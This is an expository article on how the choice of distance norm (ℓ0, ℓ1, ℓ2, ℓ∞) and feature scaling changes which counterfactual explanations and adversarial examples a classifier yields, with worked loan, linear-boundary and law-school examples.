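# Choosing a distance norm for contrastive explanations and adversarial examples

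## Inputs, explanations and four ways to measure a change

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, usually a list of numbers and categories, and returns one class from a fixed set, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a picture of handwriting. Machine learning produces many classifiers by fitting them to past examples, and few people could follow the calculation that leads from an input to its class. One way to understand a single decision is to ask what change to the input would have changed the class. Researchers on explanation ask this on behalf of the person the decision concerns, while researchers on robustness ask it because a classifier is hard to trust if a tiny, irrelevant change flips its answer. Both groups need a rule for measuring the size of a change. Several sensible rules exist, and they can lead to different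 answers for the same input and classifier.

### One loan application

Suppose a lender's classifier takes an input with three components, called features: yearly income and existing debts, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the present job. It grants the loan if income is at least 45, or if debts are at most 5 and the applicant has spent at least two years in the job. Otherwise it refuses. An applicant with an income of 30, debts of 8 and one year in the job gives the input (30, 8, 1), which the classifier refuses. This input together with its class, refusal, is the instance. In the literature, κ often denotes the classifier, v the input and c its class, so κ(v) = c.

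A counterfactual is a concrete alternative input that receives a different class. One example is (45, 8, 1), the same applicant with £15,000 more income. Another is (30, 5, 2), with £3,000 less debt and another year in the job. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. Their opening example has the same incomes, with a refusal at £30,000 that would have been an offer at £45,000. They considered a counterfactual ideal if it alters the values as little as possible. The idea comes from philosophy, where a statement beginning "if income had been higher" concerns the closest possible world in which it was higher. But they did not insist on giving only the closest counterfactual. An applicant may be unable to change the feature that the closest counterfactual changes, and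 several varied counterfactuals may then be more useful than one.

A counterfactual is a point with a value for every feature, whereas a contrastive explanation is a set of features. A set Y can change the class if some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has κ(x) ≠ c. Y is a contrastive explanation if it can change the class and no smaller set inside Y can. The refusal has two contrastive explanations, {income} and {debts, years in job}. The second set needs both features because neither lower debts alone nor a longer time in the job alone would reverse the refusal. It qualifies despite being larger than the first, since a set is minimal when it contains nothing superfluous, even if another set has fewer features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

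*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that a contrastive explanation enables a change of class without guaranteeing one, because only one suitable combination of new values has to exist. For example, an applicant with debts of 12 and three years in the job differs from the instance on exactly the features in {debts, years in job}, but the classifier still refuses the loan. The paper defines a stricter kind of explanation, which fixes the new values of some features and guarantees the new class however the others vary. An income of 45 is such an explanation here, since the classifier then grants the loan whatever the debts and years in the job.

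An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the class when held at their present values, so that every input that agrees with v on the set has class c. With income at 30 and debts at 8, the classifier refuses however long the applicant has been in the job, so {income, debts} is an abductive explanation. The other is {income, years in job}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?", and proves that the full collection of either kind determines the other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and each contrastive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every abductive explanation. In the loan example, guaranteeing the refusal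 means blocking both routes to a grant, by holding income in place and by holding either debts or years in the job.

Neither definition of a feature set contains a distance, so {income} would still be a contrastive explanation if the lender's threshold were £45 million. An adversarial example does require a distance. It is an input x that lies within a stated radius ε of the instance v and receives a different class. In symbols, ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c, where ‖x − v‖ is the size of the change from v to x. If no such input exists, the classifier is ε-robust at v, in the terminology of *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023).

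The definition of an adversarial example requires neither a motive nor a wrong new class, although the familiar cases are images that someone has altered almost imperceptibly to mislead a classifier. An applicant with an income of 30, debts of 5 and two years in the job qualifies under the lender's own rule, yet (30, 5, 2) is an adversarial example for any radius large enough to include it. Wachter and colleagues therefore described the smallest class-changing alteration of an image as "a counterfactual by a different name", given the right distance function.

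### Four distances

To measure the distance between two inputs, subtract one from the other feature by feature and take the size of the resulting vector of changes. From (30, 8, 1) to (30, 5, 2) that vector is (0, −3, 1). Most of the work on counterfactuals that Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed uses one of four measures of size. Three of the four come from a single formula. For a number p of at least 1 and a vector x of m changes, one for each feature, the p-norm is

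‖x‖_p = (|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p + … + |x_m|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. It is also called Manhattan distance because it is the length of a route along a street grid. Setting p = 2 gives the ℓ2 or Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Letting p grow without limit gives the ℓ∞ or Chebyshev distance, the largest absolute change in any one feature. The fourth measure, the ℓ0 or Hamming distance, is the number of features that change, regardless of the amount. For the change (3, −4, 0), ℓ0 = 2, ℓ1 = 3 + 4 = 7, ℓ2 = √(9 + 16) = 5 and ℓ∞ = 4.

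It is not obvious from the formula that a very large p should single out the largest change, but the proof is short. Let M be the largest absolute value in the vector. The sum inside the brackets has M^p as one of its terms, so it is at least M^p. It has m terms, none greater than M^p, so it is at most m · M^p. Taking the p-th root throughout gives

M ≤ ‖x‖_p ≤ m^(1/p) · M.

As p grows, m^(1/p) falls towards 1, and the two bounds close on M. For the change (3, −4, 0), where M = 4 and m = 3, they close quickly:

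| p | p-norm of (3, −4, 0) | Upper bound, 3^(1/p) · 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.04 |

High powers exaggerate differences. At p = 10, the change of 3 contributes 59,049 to the sum and the change of 4 contributes 1,048,576, so the smaller change barely affects the total.

The Hamming count, ℓ0, is the number of nonzero entries in a vector. It needs its own definition because the ℓp formula contains 1/p, which has no meaning at p = 0. Although it is commonly called the "0-norm", it is not a norm. A norm is never negative, is zero only for the zero vector, obeys the triangle inequality (the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes), and scales with the vector, so that doubling a vector doubles its size. As Chancelier and De Lara (2020) note in *Constant Along Primal Rays Conjugacies and the l0 Pseudonorm*,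 the count has the first three properties but not the last, which is why it is called a "pseudonorm". For example, doubling the change (3, −4, 0) to (6, −8, 0) raises ℓ1 from 7 to 14, ℓ2 from 5 to 10 and ℓ∞ from 4 to 8, but ℓ0 stays at 2.

The Hamming distance is still a distance, because it satisfies all the axioms that Létoffé and colleagues list for a distance function: a point is at distance zero from itself and at a positive distance from every other point, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. These axioms do not require scaling. However, the Hamming distance ignores how much a feature changes. Incomes of £45,000, £60,000 and £1 million are all at Hamming distance 1 from £30,000, so if income can take any value, the refused applicant has infinitely many closest counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues, whose 2026 paper builds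 one kind of explanation from all the Hamming-closest points, warn that listing them may be infeasible for this reason.

### Balls and inequalities

The ball of radius 1 around an instance is the set of all inputs at distance 1 or less from it. With two features, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners one unit from the instance along each axis in both directions, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 1. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2 parallel to the axes, because each feature can change by up to 1 regardless of the other. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, with areas of 2, about 3.14 and 4. The three boundaries meet at the four points where one feature has changed by exactly 1 and the other has not changed.

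The ℓ0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made up of the two infinite axes through the instance, because either feature can change by any amount as long as the other stays fixed. With more features, Chancelier and De Lara describe the set of changes with at most k nonzero entries as a union of coordinate subspaces, which are lines for k = 1, planes for k = 2 and so on. The diamond, the disc and the square are convex, meaning that each contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The cross is not convex, because it contains the changes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1).

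The nesting of the first three balls holds for any number of features, and it amounts to a chain of inequalities about the size of one and the same change:

ℓ∞ ≤ ℓ2 ≤ ℓ1 ≤ m · ℓ∞.

The first inequality is the bound above with p = 2. The second holds because squaring the ℓ1 distance gives the sum of squares under the root in ℓ2, plus cross terms that cannot be negative (49 against 25 in the example). The third holds because a sum of m absolute changes cannot exceed m times the largest of them. For (3, −4, 0), the chain is 4 ≤ 5 ≤ 7 ≤ 12. The Hamming distance ℓ0 cannot be ranked in this chain, because a change can be minute in every feature or enormous in just one. But it tightens the last inequality to ℓ1 ≤ ℓ0 · ℓ∞, because unchanged features add nothing to the sum. In the example, this gives 7 ≤ 8.

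When only one feature changes, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ give the change the same size. They differ most when every feature changes by the same amount, and the gap widens with the number of features. For example, if the features of a 28 by 28 pixel image are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 under ℓ∞, 2.8 under ℓ2, 78.4 under ℓ1 and 784 under ℓ0. A radius therefore means little without its norm. A classifier that is robust within some ℓ∞ radius is also robust within the same numerical radius under ℓ2 and ℓ1, because those balls lie inside the ℓ∞ ball. Robustness under ℓ2 or ℓ1 does not guarantee robustness under ℓ∞ at the same radius.

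### A quantity to minimise or a limit on where to look

Researchers use a norm in two ways. The first is to minimise distance, by searching for the nearest input with a different class. Wachter and colleagues search for an alternative input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) small, where f(x′) is the classifier's score for x′, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance from the original input x. They increase the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that minimises either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ over features on a normalised scale. The paper presents ℓ1 as a penalty on the average change, which is equivalent to penalising the total change when the number of features is fixed.

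In the loan example, which input is nearest depends on the norm. Here £1,000 and one year each count as one unit, an arbitrary scaling that a real application would have to justify. Raising income to 45 is a change of size 1 under ℓ0 and 15 under the other three norms. Paying off £3,000 and staying another year is a change of size 2 under ℓ0, 4 under ℓ1, about 3.16 under ℓ2 and 3 under ℓ∞, so the higher income is nearer only under ℓ0.

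The second use of the norm is to fix a radius and ask whether any input within it has a different class, however near or far that input lies within the radius. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) calls programs that answer this question robustness tools. With a radius of 3, the refused application has an adversarial example under ℓ∞, because (30, 5, 2) changes no feature by more than 3. Under ℓ1 it has none, because the smallest change that leads to a grant is three units of debt and one of time, a total of 4. Under ℓ2 it also has none, because the smallest distance is 3.16. The same limit can apply to contrastive and abductive explanations, which then take account only of inputs within the radius.

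A limit on ℓ0 distance ties adversarial examples directly to sets of features. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that if changing some set of k features can change the class, then an adversarial example exists within ℓ0 radius k. They also prove that if an adversarial example differs from the instance in k features, then changing those features can change the class. An adversarial example within radius k therefore shows that some set of at most k features can change the class, but not that every set of that size can. In the loan example, changing income alone can change the class, so there is an adversarial example at ℓ0 radius 1, but changing debts alone cannot. The features changed in an adversarial example are also not always a contrastive explanation, because some of the changes may be unnecessary. The input (45, 5, 1) secures the loan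 by changing income and debts, but the fall in debts contributes nothing, and dropping it leaves the contrastive explanation {income}. Minimising ℓ0 would have led to {income} at once, but never to {debts, years in job}, which is also a contrastive explanation and probably more useful to an applicant with no prospect of a 50 per cent pay rise.

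## Which change each distance selects at a straight boundary

The refused loan applicant could have been approved after either of two changes, and which change was smaller depended on the norm. For most classifiers with numerical features, infinitely many changes cross the decision boundary. When the classifier is linear, a short calculation finds the smallest one under any norm and shows why different norms select different changes.

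A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant b to get the score g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m + b. The sign of the score determines the class, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs with g(x) = 0. With two features this is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that logistic regression has the same kind of boundary, and that regulated fields such as banking often favour linear models because people can interpret them.

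### The shortest way to a score of zero

Let g be the score at the instance v. A change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_m) adds w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_m δ_m to this score. The task is to find the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖_p for which g + w·δ = 0.

The most that a change of size 1 can move the score is the dual norm of the weights, which Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, defines as the maximum of w·u over all changes u of size 1. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes to the features must add up to 1. The score moves most when only the feature with the largest absolute weight changes, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. Under ℓ∞, every feature can change by 1 at the same time, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under ℓ2, the score moves most when the change points in the direction of the weights, so the dual norm is their ordinary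 length. The dual of a p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, where 1/∞ counts as 0, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own.

Hölder's inequality extends this to changes of any size:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p.

The score can change by at most the distance moved times the largest possible change per unit of distance. The left side of the inequality is at most the sum of the products |w_i||δ_i|. Replacing every |w_i| in that sum with the largest one gives the ℓ1 bound, and replacing every |δ_i| with the largest one gives the ℓ∞ bound. The ℓ2 bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds because a vector's projection onto a line is never longer than the vector.

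Reaching the boundary means moving the score by exactly |g|, so no change of size less than |g| / ‖w‖_q can be enough. A change of exactly that size is enough if it points in the best direction, because there the score moves at the full rate ‖w‖_q. The minimum distance is therefore

|g| / ‖w‖_q.

Mangasarian (1997; journal version 1999), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave a closed formula for the nearest point on a plane under any norm. He wanted to find a plane that separates two sets of points while minimizing the total distance to the plane from points on the wrong side. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, note that others had derived such distances earlier for different purposes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, brought the formula into research on adversarial examples, using it to look for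 the smallest changes that make a neural network misclassify an image.

A point exactly on the boundary may still have the original class. In that case, no input of the other class is the nearest, because there is always another one closer to the boundary. This affects any program that returns an actual counterfactual. Otto and colleagues count the boundary as part of both regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02, which moves the input just across the boundary.

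### Three features and four answers

Huang and Marques-Silva's paper on robustness and explanation gives a classifier small enough to work through. It has three real-valued features and returns class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1.

The second condition is linear, with score g(x) = 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃. At the instance the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so a change δ must satisfy 4δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ = −2 to reach the boundary. Breaking the first condition means moving x₁ to 0 or 2, a distance of 1 under every norm. The sloping boundary is closer than that under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the limits on x₁ do not affect which change each of these norms selects.

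Under ℓ1, the minimum distance is 2/4 = 0.5, where 4 is the largest absolute weight. Only x₁ changes, giving (−0.5, 0, 0). Under ℓ2, the minimum distance is 2/√18, or about 0.471, where √18 = √(16 + 1 + 1) is the length of the weight vector. The change is a multiple of the weights, −(2/18) · (4, −1, −1), which is about (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111). Under ℓ∞, the minimum distance is 2/6 = 1/3, where 6 is the sum of the absolute weights. Every feature moves by 1/3 in the direction that lowers the score, giving (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

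The formula does not cover the Hamming distance ℓ0, because ℓ0 is not a norm. But changing any one feature with a nonzero weight is enough to bring the score to zero. Lowering x₁ by 0.5 does so, as does raising x₂ or x₃ by 2. The minimum ℓ0 distance is therefore 1, and the three features tie.

The table measures each of these changes under all four distances.

| Change to (1, 1, 1) | Nearest under | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
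|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0, 0) | ℓ1; tied under ℓ0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111) | ℓ2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| (−0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | ℓ∞ | 3 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| (0, 2, 0) | tied under ℓ0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2) | tied under ℓ0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The four distances give different explanations. Under ℓ1, the class would have been 0 if x₁ had been just under 0.5. Under ℓ2, it would have been 0 if x₁ had been just under 0.56 and x₂ and x₃ just over 1.11. Under ℓ∞, it would have been 0 if x₁ had been slightly more than a third lower and x₂ and x₃ slightly more than a third higher. ℓ0 allows any one of three explanations: the class would have been 0 if x₁ had been just under 0.5, if x₂ had been above 3, or if x₃ had been above 3. All of these statements are true of the classifier. With no limit on distance, {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃} are all contrastive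 explanations, but a radius can rule some of them out.

The smallest change under one distance can be larger than necessary under another. Here, the ℓ∞ answer makes twice the total change of the ℓ1 answer, while the ℓ1 answer moves one feature 1.5 times as far as the ℓ∞ answer moves any feature. These gaps can grow much larger with more features. Suppose a linear score covers the 784 pixels of a small image, with every weight equal to 1 and a score of 1 at the instance. Changing a single pixel by 1 reaches the boundary, at an ℓ1 distance of 1. The distance to the boundary is 1/28 under ℓ2 and 1/784 under ℓ∞, so many imperceptible changes of about 0.0013 per pixel can together change the class.

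### From one feature to all of them

At a straight boundary, ℓ1 generally changes only the feature with the largest effect on the score per unit, ℓ2 changes features in proportion to their weights, and ℓ∞ changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount. Under ℓ0, the change can be to any single feature with a nonzero weight, however far it has to move. Because the ℓ1 choice depends on effect per unit, measuring a feature in different units can change which feature ℓ1 selects.

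The three norms are points on a continuous scale. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the formula in *DeepFool* makes the size of each feature's change proportional to |w_i|^(q−1), and q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1). When p is close to 1 this exponent is huge, so even a modest lead in weight gives one feature almost all of the change. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the changes are in proportion to the weights. As p grows the exponent falls towards 0, and differences in weight stop mattering. In the example x₁ has four times the weight of x₂:

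| p | Nearest change | Change in x₁ relative to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | x₂ does not change |
| 1.5 | (−0.485, 0.030, 0.030) | 16 times |
| 2 | (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111) | 4 times |
| 4 | (−0.380, 0.240, 0.240) | 1.59 times |
| 10 | (−0.350, 0.300, 0.300) | 1.17 times |
| ∞ | (−0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | equal |

The changes to x₂ and x₃ are exactly zero only at p = 1. At p = 1.5 they are small but not zero, so a reader of the explanation would still have three features to consider.

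This can also be explained geometrically, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does for the related problem of finding the smallest vector that satisfies some linear equations. If a ball around the instance grows until it first touches the boundary, the point of contact is the closest change. In three dimensions the ℓ1 ball is a double pyramid with its six corners on the axes, where only one feature has changed. In the example, the corner where x₁ decreases touches first. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and at its corners every feature has changed by the same amount. The ℓ2 ball has no corners and, as *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) puts it, does not favour any direction, so the slope of the boundary alone determines where they meet.

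The picture suggests why ℓ1 favours sparse changes, and a result in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) makes it possible to prove this. Every change in the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is a weighted average of changes that each move one feature by at most 1. The effect of that average on a linear score is the same weighted average of the individual effects, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore, for any change to several features, some one-feature change of no greater ℓ1 size has at least as large an effect on the score. The ℓ2 ball also contains changes to several features that are not averages of its one-feature changes, which is why changing several features can have a larger effect than changing one under ℓ2.

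The proof extends beyond a single straight boundary to any case where the instance's current class occupies a convex region. If such a region contains all the corners of an ℓ1 ball, it also contains everything between them, which is the whole ball, so a growing ball cannot leave the region before one of its corners does. Class 1 in the example is convex even with the limits on x₁ included.

The answers also differ in how much they disclose about the classifier. The ℓ2 change is a multiple of the weights, so (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111) shows that the weights are in the ratio 4 to −1 to −1. The counterfactual itself is a point on the boundary, and the ratio and this point together determine the plane. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear boundary whenever the norm is smooth, as ℓ2 is. The ℓ1 answer shows only that no feature has a larger weight in absolute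 value than x₁, and the ℓ∞ answer shows only the signs of the weights. For these two norms, their method needs one more counterfactual than there are features, or four for three features. A lender therefore gives away more of its formula with a single ℓ2 explanation, although anyone who can request several explanations can also recover the formula under ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

### Capped features, ties and curves

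Real features have limits. An applicant's debts cannot fall below zero, and a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Suppose x₁ in the example can fall by at most 0.4. This rules out the ℓ1 answer of (−0.5, 0, 0). The best ℓ1 alternative lowers x₁ by 0.4, which takes 1.6 off the score, and takes off the remaining 0.4 by changing x₂, x₃ or both. The total change rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the explanation now involves at least two features. The ℓ2 answer becomes (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), and its distance rises only from 0.471 to 0.490. The ℓ∞ answer stays the same because it lowers x₁ by only 1/3.

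In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) use this spillover to alter only a few pixels of an image. Their method moves the feature with the largest weight as far as necessary or as its limit allows, then moves the feature with the next largest weight, and stops on reaching the boundary. They had found that ignoring the limits until the end works badly. On the VGG-16 network, an ℓ1 version of DeepFool changed the class of almost every image by altering an average of 0.037 per cent of the pixels, but many of the new pixel values lay outside the valid range of 0 to 255. After the researchers clipped them to that range, only 13 per cent of the images still changed class. They observe that clipping matters much less for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because those norms spread small changes over nearly all the pixels and few values leave the range.

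Several changes can also tie for nearest under ℓ1. If the weights in the example were (4, −4, −1) and the score were still 2, either lowering x₁ by 0.5 or raising x₂ by 0.5 would be a nearest change. So would lowering x₁ by 0.25 and raising x₂ by 0.25, or any other split with the same total. Otto and colleagues point out that a program may return one of these mixed answers, and that moving the entire change onto one of the tied features gives a one-feature answer at the same distance. In the image with 784 equal weights, changing every pixel by 1/784 is also an ℓ1-nearest change. Without caps, a straight boundary always has a sparse nearest change, but minimising ℓ1 does not guarantee finding it.

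Near-ties can be more troublesome because they aren't visible in the output. With weights of (4, −3.99, −1), the ℓ1 explanation changes only x₁, but with (4, −4.01, −1) it changes only x₂. Retraining a classifier on slightly different data could easily shift a weight by that much. The ℓ2 explanation would barely change. Under ℓ∞, a feature with zero weight can change by any amount up to the minimum distance without increasing that distance, so a program that minimises ℓ∞ may report changes that have no effect on the classifier's output.

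When there are more than two classes, the norm can also determine which class the counterfactual belongs to. A linear classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap in scores by the dual norm of the difference in weights, then take the smallest distance. Suppose two rivals, B and C, both trail the predicted class by 2, with weight differences of (4, 0, 0) for B and (3, 3, 0) for C. B is 0.5 away under every norm, while C is 0.667 away under ℓ1, 0.471 under ℓ2 and 0.333 under ℓ∞. The nearest counterfactual therefore belongs to B under ℓ1 and to C under the other two.

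A bent or curved boundary can make the ℓ1 answer dense, so that it changes many features. In the loan example, the nearest grant under ℓ1 changed both debts and years in the job rather than income alone. The region of refusals there is not convex. With an income of 30, the classifier refuses an applicant with debts of 2 and one year in the job, and another with debts of 6 and three years, but it accepts the applicant halfway between them. A smooth curve can have the same effect. Suppose an instance is at (0, 0) and the classifier changes its answer once √x₁ + √x₂ reaches 1. Raising one feature alone requires a change of 1, but raising both by 0.25 is enough, for a total of 0.5, because the first small increase in each feature has the greatest effect.

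Chou and colleagues write in their review that ℓ1 "enforces sparsity", which is too strong as a general statement. *A Sparsity Algorithm with Applications to Corporate Credit Rating* (2021) searches for changes that would improve the rating a neural network gives a company. The paper replaces ℓ0 with ℓ1 to make the problem manageable, but warns that the result is "not necessarily sparse". Its method lets the user specify in advance which features may change.

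How well the straight-boundary rule applies to a neural network depends on how much the network's boundary bends near the instance. Modas and colleagues cite evidence that the boundaries of leading image classifiers curve little close to typical images, which makes a flat approximation useful. But they call those boundaries "only locally flat", and an ℓ1 change can carry the input outside the neighbourhood where the approximation holds. SparseFool then makes a new flat approximation from the point it has reached, and repeats this until the class changes. DeepFool works similarly under ℓ2, and the DeepFool paper acknowledges that the result may not be the smallest possible change.

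## Scaling numbers and encoding categories before measuring

When the decision boundary is linear, the nearest counterfactual under ℓ1 changes the feature with the largest weight. But a weight is an effect per unit, so it depends on the choice of unit. If a lender recorded debts in pounds instead of thousands of pounds and divided the corresponding weight by 1,000, the classifier would be the same, but the nearest counterfactual might be different.

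### A change of units

The score from the three-feature example, g(x) = 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, is 2 at the instance (1, 1, 1). Measuring the second feature in units ten times larger changes its value at the instance from 1 to 0.1 and its weight from −1 to −10, so every input keeps its score. Under ℓ1, the nearest change was to lower x₁ by 0.5, but it is now to raise x₂ by 0.2 of the new units, which lowers the score by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The table gives the nearest changes before and after rescaling, all in the original units.

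| Distance | Original units | Second feature in units ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | any one feature | any one feature |
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| ℓ2 | (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111) | (−0.068, 1.709, 0.017) |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (−0.133, 1.333, 0.133) |

Only ℓ0 is unaffected, since a feature has either changed or not, whatever its unit.

The usual remedy is to divide each change δ_i by s_i, a measure of how much the feature varies in a dataset, normally the classifier's training set. The scaled ℓ1 distance is then |δ₁|/s₁ + … + |δ_m|/s_m, and the other norms use the same scaled changes. Making a unit ten times larger makes both the change and the divisor ten times smaller, so the distance stays the same. A change of one s_i moves a linear score by w_i s_i, so ℓ1 now picks the feature with the largest |w_i| s_i. The result still depends on which measure of spread the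 programmer chose.

### Range, standard deviation and MAD

Three divisors are common. For a feature with values a₁, …, a_n in the dataset, they are:

range = max(a_j) − min(a_j)

standard deviation = √(((a₁ − mean)² + … + (a_n − mean)²) / n)

median absolute deviation (MAD) = median of |a₁ − median|, …, |a_n − median|

Dividing each feature's differences by its range makes the largest difference in the data count as 1. Many programs do this in advance with min-max scaling, which replaces each value a with (a − min)/(max − min). Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, together with ℓ1, as a sensible first choice. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) gives an example from housing data, where the MAD is 1 for bedrooms and 608.5 for square feet. An extra bedroom then counts as much as 608.5 extra square feet,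 whereas without scaling it would count as much as one extra square foot.

The range and the standard deviation are both sensitive to extreme values. The manual page for *mad*, the function that computes the MAD in the statistical language R, illustrates the difference with the numbers 1 to 9. Replacing the 9 with 100 leaves the MAD at 2, but the other two divisors grow enormously:

| Values | Range | Standard deviation | MAD |
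|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, …, 8, 9 | 8 | 2.58 | 2 |
| 1, 2, …, 8, 100 | 99 | 30.09 | 2 |

A change of 4 is half the range in the first row and 4 per cent of the range in the second. Similarly, a single billionaire in a lender's records would widen the income range so much that changing anyone else's income would add almost nothing to the distance.

The MAD fails in a different way. It is zero whenever more than half the values are equal, because their common value is then the median and most deviations from it are zero. This happens easily with features such as missed payments or capital gains, where most people have none. Programs then need a substitute. The documentation of DiCE, an open-source toolkit for generating counterfactuals, mentions only "a practical value". *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) used a preset unit for the feature or,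 if there was none, 0.000001, which turns a change of 1 into a distance of a million. The paper warns that some features can therefore contribute very large distances, particularly in Adult, a census dataset. Its proximity score is 1/(1 + distance), and the main version of its method averaged 0.055 on Adult and 0.692 on a set of loan applications. Those figures are not good evidence that the Adult counterfactuals required people to change more.

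None of these divisors measures how hard it is for a person to change a feature. In DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, the default weights for Adult are the inverses of the MADs after min-max scaling. They treat age as about seven times as hard to change as a category, and weekly working hours as about three times as hard to change as age. Ages in the data run from 17 to 90 and hours from 1 to 99, so the weights imply MADs of roughly ten years and four or five hours. Growing ten years older therefore adds as much distance as working four or five more hours a week. The page acknowledges that this may sound odd and explains that ages vary more than hours. Setting both weights to 1 was no better, because most of the resulting counterfactuals pushed age and hours to their extremes.

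### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues showed in an experiment how much scaling can matter. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grade-point average (GPA), admission test (LSAT) score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They normalised the predicted grades so that 0 was average. For each of five people, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly 0. Two of the five had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals had to lower the predicted grade.

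The first search used squared ℓ2 distance without scaling. It gave race meaningless values of 0.3 and 0.9 for the first two people, and −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0 for the others. Limiting race to values from 0 to 1 would have ruled out the negative values but not the fractions. The researchers instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer answer. They repeated this with two scaled distances. The table gives GPA first and LSAT second, and race is white in every counterfactual.

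| Person | Predicted grade | Actual values | Unscaled ℓ2 | Scaled ℓ2 | MAD-weighted ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (black) | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 (black) | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

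Without scaling, a one-point change in GPA adds as much to the distance as a one-point change in LSAT score, although the five LSAT scores differ by up to 30 points and the GPAs by only 1.3. Most of the change was therefore in GPA. For an average prediction, Person 5 would have needed a GPA of 8.4 and Person 2 a GPA of −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With scaling, no GPA moved by more than 0.2, and nearly all the change was in the LSAT score. With MAD-weighted ℓ1, GPA did not change at all, and Person 1's explanation was simply that an LSAT score of 34.0 would have led to an average prediction.

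For Persons 3 and 4, race changed from black to white under every distance, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Race stayed the same for the other three people, but the paper warns that this does not show it was irrelevant to their predictions.

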